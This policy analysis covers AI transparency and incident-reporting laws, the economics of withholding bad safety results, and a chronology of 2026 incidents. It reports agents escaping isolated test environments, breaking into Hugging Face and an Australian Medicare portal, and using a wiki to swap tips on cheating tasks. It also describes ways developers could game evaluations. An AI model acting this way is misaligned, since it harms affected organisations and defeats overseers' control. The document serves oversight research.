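A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all the required information is enough.

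The state gets only summaries of these assessments, so the developer decides what to leave out. Reporting only the best of five runs might well count as a materially misleading statement. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer could say it believed the other four runs had technical faults. A court could settle the dispute by examining the records, but an official who reads only the published summary wouldn't know to ask about the other runs.

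A developer may also remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must normally describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. That section of the law has no similar rule for raw test results that were left out of a report.

The incident rules have a high threshold. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Kodama and Chen add unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury. Under the definitions in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the thresholds for a catastrophic risk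 are harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under these rules. The attack apparently killed or injured nobody, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The rule on deception might apply, since OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, that they did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for deception tests may not help OpenAI, because it was testing the agents' hacking, but the other two points are disputable.

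Under the European Code, the same attack would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, so its report would have been due by July 26 at the latest, although the AI Office could not yet enforce the Code. One of the two models involved had not been released, which might have given OpenAI grounds to dispute that it had to report. New York's 72-hour deadline would be shorter, but only for incidents that meet the state's own definition.

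Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and added the good-faith exemption. They also made the summaries about internal use confidential, so only the state sees them.

A company that trained a model above the threshold and earns less than $500 million a year must still report incidents and avoid false statements, but the civil penalty clause, as Kodama and Chen quote it, applies only to large developers. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the law gives members of the public no right to sue over a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

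### Auditors and verification organisations

The developer writes all of these filings, so regulators need someone who can compare them with what happened inside the company.

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require third-party audits, starting in 2028. California's SB 1047, which Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them, but SB 53 does not. State Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that the requirement could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

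For now, California has chosen to improve the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed two complementary laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how organisations apply for this status, what they must show, and when they lose it.

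To limit conflicts of interest, the final text of the second law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organisation take money from the company it assesses only at reasonable market rates, and only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organisation must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The agency can consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend an organisation.

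These rules don't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient organisation on the list, or from switching to another after a bad report. A verifier that refuses to change its results to suit developers may still gain a reputation for being difficult and lose business. ARI proposed a second auditor assigned by the government and a common fund for fees, but SB 813 includes neither.

The larger gap in SB 813 is access. The bill gives verification organisations no right to see any particular records, so they will see only what their contracts with developers allow. Each year they must send the agency and the legislature summaries of their standards and methods, along with changes in their funding, but they need not report what they found in any model. A verification organisation could discover that a developer had left out its worst test results and tell the developer without telling the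 state.

The law also explicitly lets companies develop or deploy AI without hiring a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. An early version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

A voluntary scheme may lead to a compulsory one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects "more required or expected audits." She also thinks safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to check against, which California doesn't yet have. OpenAI welcomed the laws as a step in the right direction but would prefer federal rules requiring independent assessments.

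### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things auditors didn't think to ask about. They know which tests their colleagues repeated, and they may have been present when someone decided to leave out a result.

SB 53 gives special protection to staff in California whose jobs involve assessing or managing risk. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover reports to journalists. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates. Employees can sue a developer that retaliates.

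Other employees in California have a more general protection under state labour law, which covers reports that the company has broken a law. Some safety reports fall under neither protection. Suppose an engineer who maintains test servers notices that agents could get out of a supposedly isolated environment. The special protection doesn't apply, because the engineer has no role in managing risk. The general one applies only if the engineer reasonably believes that the flaw breaks a law, and a badly secured test may not.

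It would break SB 53, though, if the developer had promised a secure environment in its framework. A detailed framework therefore protects more whistleblowers, because more kinds of carelessness break the law, and this gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. One excluded contractors, which matters because developers often bring in outside testers. A contractor who finds a dangerous capability may have signed a confidentiality agreement and may depend on the developer for future work.

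In Europe, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The AI Office has an online tool for receiving these reports. Since August 2026, staff whose contracts come under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's whistleblowing directive. Staff with American contracts have to rely on their employer's promise and on American law.

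### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months and would be much more likely than a visitor to notice a missing test. OpenAI has promised its four outside assessors wide access, which would also let them check many of the statements in a system card.

In this respect embedded evaluators resemble the resident examiners that some regulators station in banks, except that a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. The developer chooses the evaluators, can limit what they see, and can end the arrangement, so evaluators who want to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism. The pledges also give officials no legal right to learn what the evaluators find.

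California might eventually make the promise a legal requirement. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of the companies' frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The table compares the people who can now check a developer's filings.

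| Checker | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator under the EU Code | The developer engages the evaluator | The model and documents, to the extent that the risk assessment needs them | The developer, which describes the testing in its report to the AI Office |
| The AI Office or its experts | The Commission | Documents, the model and, on request, source code | The AI Office |
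| California verification organisation | The developer chooses and may pay | What the contract allows | The developer; the state gets a yearly report on methods |
| Whistleblower | Nobody; the developer already employs them | What their job shows them | The Attorney General, federal authorities or managers, in California |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer chooses | What the developer agrees to show | Whoever the agreement names |

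Only whistleblowers and the staff and experts of Europe's AI Office can check a filing without the developer's invitation. The Office therefore has a stronger check available than any American state does, as long as it has enough staff to use it.

### How California has carried out SB 53

The most substantial study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on November 10, 2026. Scott Singer was the lead writer, and Marta Ziosi was among the contributors. *Trust but Verify* is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. It says the law has the limited purpose of producing evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. Policymakers could lock in poor rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, developers design their own safeguards and disclose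 the evidence, and public bodies are supposed to check the developers' claims.

Singer and colleagues point out that in the law's first year, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission. Dangers that were hypothetical when California passed the law had now been documented. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, so they treat SB 53 as a first step and want California to do more in three areas.

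- Evaluation. The state needs a stronger supply of people and organisations able to test models and assess developers' claims.
- Incidents. The government has to receive enough information about serious ones, which the present definitions may not ensure.
- Recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Progress could then become much faster than lawmakers had assumed.

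They also identify choices that California can make in carrying out the law, such as which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should deal with first. A framework that names the test, the pass mark and the response is easy to enforce, but requiring one gives developers more reason to set a pass mark they can easily meet. New York has chosen to require more detail, so researchers should be able to compare the two approaches from 2027.

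The study gives good reasons to strengthen checking, but it is less useful for judging whether SB 53 has made developers behave more safely. Some of its contributors have moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Since finishing their work on the study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but they show how few people know this subject well and how soon any regulator would face capture.

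### Enforcement so far

As of the beginning of December 2026, California does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53. The first public accusation came in February, within weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Such confidentiality is normal, but it means outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the accusation and found nothing, or never examined it.

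The first big case began on November 16, 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares, rather than on SB 53. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither depends on its narrow definition of an incident.

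According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants a court to order OpenAI to change those practices, which could affect the company more than the penalties. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling out one company for a problem that all the major developers have found.

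The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Nobody has tested these figures in court, and the two counts may use different definitions. If the figures are right, officials relying on OpenAI's public statements would have learned of only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

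Regulators may not get full answers even when they question a developer directly. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. When it sued less than seven weeks later, it complained that the company still hadn't answered detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem was unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

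Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom published the recommendations he had ordered in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum safety standards instead of relying, as it does now, on rules that each developer writes. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

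Together these changes would move California much of the way from relying on published reports to supervising developers, but most would need new legislation. Congress could also block them by passing the FRONTIER Act, whose July text would override new state rules on auditing and incident reporting.

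## When a developer has reason to disclose bad results

All of these laws call for developers to disclose results that could delay a release or become evidence in a lawsuit. Economists have long studied when people will volunteer bad news. Their first prediction was surprisingly hopeful, and much of the later work explains why it is often wrong.

### Why silence can give a developer away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a seller who knows how good a product is. They found that if the seller can prove any true claim about the product, buyers end up learning everything the seller knows about its quality, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts.

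Suppose every frontier model has a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each developer knows its own model's score. It can show the regulator that score or stay silent, but it can't fake a score. The safer the regulator believes a model to be, the sooner it allows the release.

Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average score, 0.5, so any developer with a better score would gain by disclosing it. Once those developers disclose, the rest average 0.25, so those above 0.25 now gain by disclosing too. The next average is 0.125, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen without fines or a disclosure law, but it depends on several assumptions, most of which fit frontier AI poorly.

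- The regulator can check what the developer shows it. Outsiders often have no reliable way to do so, as Brundage (2026) warns.
- Disclosure costs nothing. In reality it can give away trade secrets or help attackers.
- The developer always wants its model to look safer. But a high score on a hacking test may also attract customers, so some bad results are good advertising.
- The regulator treats silence as bad news. This is difficult when almost everyone is silent. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any risks from AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them.
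- The regulator knows that the developer has evidence.

Disclosure costs matter only if they are large compared with what disclosure is worth. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible as long as disclosing, after its cost, leaves no one worse off than being assumed to be the worst. A fixed cost breaks this condition near the bottom of the scale. If developers are spread evenly on a safety scale from 0 to 1 and disclosing costs the equivalent of 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent. Regulators would judge silent developers by their average of 0.1, and even a developer at 0.2 would net only 0.1 by disclosing.

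In real markets, often only some companies disclose voluntarily. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) gives the example of food, where makers of healthier products volunteer nutrition facts and the others often don't. Frontier AI looks similar. Of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only four both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

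### When the regulator can't tell whether evidence exists

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that the seller is known to have evidence, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed his model in 1988. In their version, the seller sometimes has no evidence and can't prove that it has none, so a seller with bad evidence can pass for one without any.

When an AI developer says it has no evidence of a problem, the claim is believable whether or not it is true, because the developer may never have run the relevant test or its monitoring may have missed an incident. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two of the cases it reported.

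Suppose that a developer has evidence with probability p, and that the regulator treats every silent developer as if its score were t. A developer with evidence will disclose a score above t and withhold one below it. The regulator's guess is right only if t is the true average score of the silent developers, who come in two groups. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average score is 1/2. A share pt are hiding bad results, and their average is t/2. So

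t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

which rearranges to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

With p = 0.75, s is 0.5 and t is one third. Of 100 developers, 25 have no evidence and 25 are hiding scores that average one sixth. The average for all 50 silent developers is one third, which equals t.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Share of developers with evidence who hide it | Number hiding, per 100 developers | Number silent, per 100 developers |
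|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21 | 71 |
| 75% | 33% | 25 | 50 |
| 96% | 17% | 16 | 20 |
| 99% | 9% | 9 | 10 |

Even when 96 per cent of developers have evidence, they hide the worst sixth of the results, which are the ones a regulator most needs. About 9,999 developers in every 10,000 would need to have evidence to cut the hidden share to 1 per cent. The third column also shows that the number of developers hiding bad results rises when the chance of having evidence goes from 50 to 75 per cent, which may surprise anyone who wants to encourage testing.

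A developer can hide a bad result by claiming that it has none to report. The law can remove this excuse by requiring the test and making the developer register its plan before running it. The regulator then knows that a result exists, and can infer that it is bad if the developer doesn't disclose it. Officials don't have to see the result to make this inference, but they do have to notice that it is missing.

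Registration alone could make things worse, because developers decide how much to test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) shows that when evidence is expensive and outsiders can watch a firm gather it, the firm can commit to gathering less. That result assumes the firm can't hide or falsify what it finds. If it can, visible testing may well be better. Still, a register of whatever tests a developer chooses is a weak tool, and needs to be paired with a list of compulsory tests.

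Compulsory tests leave some room for evasion too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a developer can cheat on an evaluation, including putting little effort into drawing out a dangerous ability and giving outside testers a weaker version of the model. A developer can also avoid documenting dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that lawyers commonly advise this, since the documents could help an opponent in court. It proposes requiring documentation and having outsiders examine it, so that a missing record becomes a problem for the company.

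### Reporting the best of several runs

Dye's model assumes that a developer has at most one result, but a real developer has many and can choose which to disclose. In the earlier invented example, a test misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If a developer runs that test five times on a dangerous model, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and the developer can publish that result without falsifying anything. Ten runs raise the chance to 89 per cent.

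The same five runs would be excellent evidence if the regulator saw all of them, because a dangerous model would pass all five in only about 3 cases in 10,000. But if each run wrongly flags a safe model 10 per cent of the time, 41 per cent of safe models will be flagged at least once in five runs. A rule that failed a model for a single flag would therefore give honest developers a good reason to stop after one run.

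Repeated runs of an AI test are rarely independent. A test that misses a danger because it contains the wrong questions will probably miss it again, so these figures overstate how much a developer gains by repeating the same test. The developer gains more by varying the prompts, the grading or the tools until a run shows no danger.

People who judge evidence don't reliably account for this kind of selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which researchers could manipulate their samples to win approval. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators didn't, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate their samples.

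Developers can also choose to test a model only with its safeguards on or only with them off. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that either result can mislead on its own, and finds that companies rarely run both tests.

### Persuading an approver who sees everything

Even a developer that hides nothing can influence the approval decision by choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for tests and a regulator that sees every result. Both start with the same belief about whether the product is good and update it as results arrive. The firm earns the same amount from approval whether or not the product is good, but the regulator benefits only if it is good. The firm therefore stops testing as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for approval, and gives up if approval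 becomes too unlikely to justify paying for more tests.

In the earlier example, 50 models in 1,000 were dangerous and the harm from each was 50 times the benefit of a release. A regulator should therefore approve any model with less than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose testing took no time or money. Developers would test each model until its chance of being dangerous fell to exactly 2 per cent, or until they were certain that it was dangerous. The regulator would then approve all 950 safe models and about 19 dangerous ones. Every report would be complete and true, yet the expected harm from the approved models would equal their total benefit.

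Henry and Ottaviani compared three ways to divide the power, which they match to stages in American drug regulation.

1. The firm may ask for approval once, and the regulator must say yes or no. This gives the outcome just described. It resembles the early twentieth century, when doctors judged whatever evidence drug companies offered.
2. The regulator may keep asking for more evidence, as after 1938. It demands more before approving, but the firm pays for the tests, so the firm abandons unpromising products sooner, including some good ones.
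3. The regulator commits in advance to a fixed standard, as after 1962. It does best by choosing one slightly easier than it would otherwise demand, because the firm then keeps testing for longer. Both sides do at least as well as under the second arrangement.

When tests are free and delay doesn't matter, the third arrangement produces no errors. When testing is expensive or slow, the first is often better for society, because a demanding regulator ignores the firm's costs and profits and so drives away too many good products. This is a serious argument against strict approval, but how far it applies to AI depends on numbers nobody has measured. Tests of a frontier model probably cost little compared with training it, but a month's delay could cost a great deal. The theoretical model also treats approval as irreversible, which fits open weights much better than a hosted chatbot.

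According to a footnote in the article, the results would be the same if only the firm saw the evidence and could choose what to reveal, provided that the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. So the regulator needs to know how much testing took place, which a register would show, even if it doesn't see each result as it arrives.

### How large a penalty makes honesty pay

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that people who have broken a rule will report it if the sanction for reporting is no more than the sanction for being caught hiding it, multiplied by the chance of being caught. They recommend setting the sanction for reporting equal to that product. People then break the rule no more often than before, but the authority saves the cost of catching those who confess and can concentrate on checking everyone else.

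A developer with a bad test result faces much the same choice, even if the result breaks no rule. If reporting honestly costs it D in delay, and officials detect hiding with probability q, the penalty must be at least D/q to deter hiding. With a delay worth $50 million and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least $500 million. This includes all the developer's losses from being caught, so if it then has to serve the same $50 million delay, the fine itself could be $450 million.

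California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, one five-hundredth of the amount needed. Even if detection were certain, a developer would rather pay $1 million than lose $50 million by disclosing bad results. The state could perhaps count misleading statements as separate violations, but it would need hundreds of them. The European maximum, $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in turnover, would make honesty less expensive than concealment if the chance of detection was above about 3 per cent.

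Where the law caps the penalty, officials can change only the chance of detection and D. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent would reduce the $500 million to $100 million. A shorter delay for developers that report promptly would lower D. But if the delay costs developers nothing, they have less reason to avoid bad results in the first place, which is a problem for offers of immunity.

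Fines can't deter false reports that are impossible to detect. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this in insurance for any finite penalty when the false report is profitable. The insurer can improve its checks, stop accepting that kind of report, or tolerate some lying. A regulator might take the second option by refusing to accept "no significant findings" and asking instead for the number of runs and the score of each.

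Larger penalties can even backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a result from Dye (2017), in which a seller that hid bad news must later compensate buyers for overpaying. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about silence and pay more, which makes staying silent more attractive to the seller. A regulator would make a similar mistake if it worried less about silent developers because the fines were high, since no fine makes up for a catastrophe.

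### Reputation, future dealings and staff

A developer that gets caught also loses customers and its supervisor's trust, and these losses count towards the $500 million. If that trust would save the developer $20 million on each of its next ten releases, losing it amounts to a $200 million penalty, and the rest of the penalty needs to be only $300 million. The trust is worth much less to a developer that cares only about its next release.

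Concern for reputation may lead a developer to disclose its worst results but withhold those that are only moderately bad. *Damages and Materiality* reports that Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) added reputational harm to a model like Dye's and found that firms disclose results above an upper cutoff or below a lower one, and withhold those in between. A developer that behaved this way would disclose a serious break-in but not a fairly bad test result.

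*Unmitigated?* argues that companies that disclose AI risks gain little credit and may attract criticism, because so few others disclose them. A rule that requires every developer to report at the same time removes that disadvantage.

Employees mainly affect the chance of detection. If ten people know about a hidden result and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will, and the penalty needed to deter hiding it falls from $500 million to about $125 million. If legal protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 10 per cent, the penalty needed would fall to about $77 million. But colleagues don't decide independently. A developer that fears leaks can also tell fewer people, though this would leave fewer people able to fix the problem.

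Congress is considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law (Tech Policy Press, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*). In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract, and they want it to cover employees who report breaches of state AI laws. Companies can also neutralise whistleblower laws through agreements that they require employees to sign, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

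### Formal models of AI regulation

Several models from 2025 and 2026 apply this sort of theory to AI, though none of those below covers Dye's case, in which the regulator can't tell whether the developer has evidence. They are mostly about how to make companies comply or declare their performance honestly.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) assumes that a regulator can see only how a model behaves on a limited set of test data. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps the price it may charge based on how the model performs. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider with a non-compliant model expects to lose money and stays out, while a provider with a compliant model expects a profit. This assumes providers are rational and know how their own models will perform.

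They prove that such a scheme can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant providers only if the set of non-compliant models includes its own boundary and every random mixture of those models is also non-compliant. Checklists often fail the second condition. Suppose a model must score above 60 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 100 and 40, another scores 40 and 100, and both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random will average 70 on both tests and pass, although neither model has improved. The regulator can prevent this by setting a stricter standard, but this will also exclude some compliant providers. Since most AI laws list several separate risks, the problem could be common.

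Under the scheme in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), the company that deploys a system declares in advance how well the system will perform. The penalty is set by a scoring rule, a formula under which a company expects to pay least by declaring what it believes. A simple rule charges the square of the difference between the declared chance of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A company that believes its system fails 10 per cent of the time expects to pay 0.090 per use if it declares 10 per cent, and 0.096 if it declares 2 per cent.

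The scheme stops working if the company controls who decides what counts as a failure. It also does not yet handle systems that change the conditions they work in. The only tests so far are simulations with synthetic data. It would suit frequent, visible errors far better than catastrophes, which are too rare to score.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) is about safety standards, not disclosure. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose system, another adapts it for a particular use, and the regulator sets minimum safety levels with strict penalties. A weak minimum that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

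Developers can also stay out of a voluntary scheme if they dislike its penalties. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an informal model in a draft post on the forum LessWrong, considers one developer that decides whether to join a scheme and then whether to obey it. The scheme has to offer enough to make joining worthwhile and enforce its rules well enough to make obeying worthwhile. A $500 million penalty for hiding a test would deter only developers that the law compels to take part or that gain more than they risk by joining.

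## How reliable developers' disclosures have been

In theory, a developer will withhold some bad results when a regulator can't tell whether it has any. The incidents of 2026 allow a partial check of this prediction, because journalists, investigators and Australian officials have since established when developers learned about some of them. A developer may fail to report an incident because it never noticed, because it noticed late, or because it knew and said nothing. The reason matters for policy because better monitoring can help only with the first two, while a fine for concealment can deter only the last.

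### The incidents of 2026, by date

In each of these cases, AI agents did something during testing, training or internal work that their developer had not authorised.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and a German wiki | From May, for about two months | Weeks before September 4 | A moderator was deleting the agents' pages in June | September 4, from Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 |
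| OpenAI and Medicare | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the Australian prime minister |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | Warning signs in May and June; traced to its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face caught the attack itself | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 |
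| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI's own monitoring | October 3 and 6 | The same days | OpenAI listed no outside party | October 20 |

Anthropic's three cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, Anadolu Agency reported on July 31. The date of Google's case is less certain than the others. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists Google among four developers that confirmed containment failures in September, but the May date for the Gemini case comes from a Ukrainian news story, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026). Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

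Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the July attack when it reported it to the police and published a notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The blogger Dubach's reconstruction dates the first recovered action to July 9 and places the agents in Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 until the company cut them off on July 13.

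OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

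If a regulator had asked OpenAI on July 1 to list its serious safety problems, an honest answer could have left out the alert, because the people who saw it hadn't thought it serious. A developer can only report what its staff recognise as worth reporting, so the warning could go unreported without anyone hiding it.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare case has the fullest public record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony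 Albanese told the public two weeks later.

The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI may have been unaware of the break-in for up to 54 of those days, and it knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The government was mostly responsible for the final 14 days of delay, after OpenAI had sent its email.

OpenAI had written to Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took five days to confirm the weakness and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office learned of it on September 19. By then the agency's chief information security officer had said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing without mutual consent. Officials wanted control over the timing too, which is understandable while engineers are still fixing a weakness, so a late announcement isn't always the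 developer's choice.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected, but had since learned that it was better to tell people early with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Albanese had already complained that the company took "way too long", Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

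No patient records appear to have been involved, so the harm was small. The case is useful because Services Australia didn't know about the problem and depended entirely on OpenAI to find and disclose it. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruders and would have published something whatever OpenAI did. Services Australia's position was therefore much closer to that of a regulator reading a developer's test results.

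### What developers found only when they looked

OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches while reviewing old training and testing records after the Hugging Face attack. The review goes back to November 2025 and covers around 50 petabytes of data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. By September 26 the company had warned over 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

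In early July, before the review, OpenAI could have told a regulator everything it knew and still left out most of what its records contained. Penalties for lying wouldn't have changed that, but a duty to search the records might have, as might examiners who asked how much of the agents' activity anyone was monitoring.

The review also makes developers hard to compare. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it hadn't found any cases there like OpenAI's. That may be because its agents behaved better or because it had looked at fewer records. OpenAI appears in most of this account partly because its agents caused the worst incidents and partly because it has since published so much about them. A regulator that ranked developers by the number of incidents they reported would punish those that search hardest.

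### What OpenAI knew and did not say

The clearest case of a developer not disclosing an incident involves a German wiki. From May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in their tasks. In late August, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by agents while searching the internet for this sort of behaviour. Reuters published their findings on September 4. According to its story, which NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

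Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, adds that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nobody has tested these accounts under oath.

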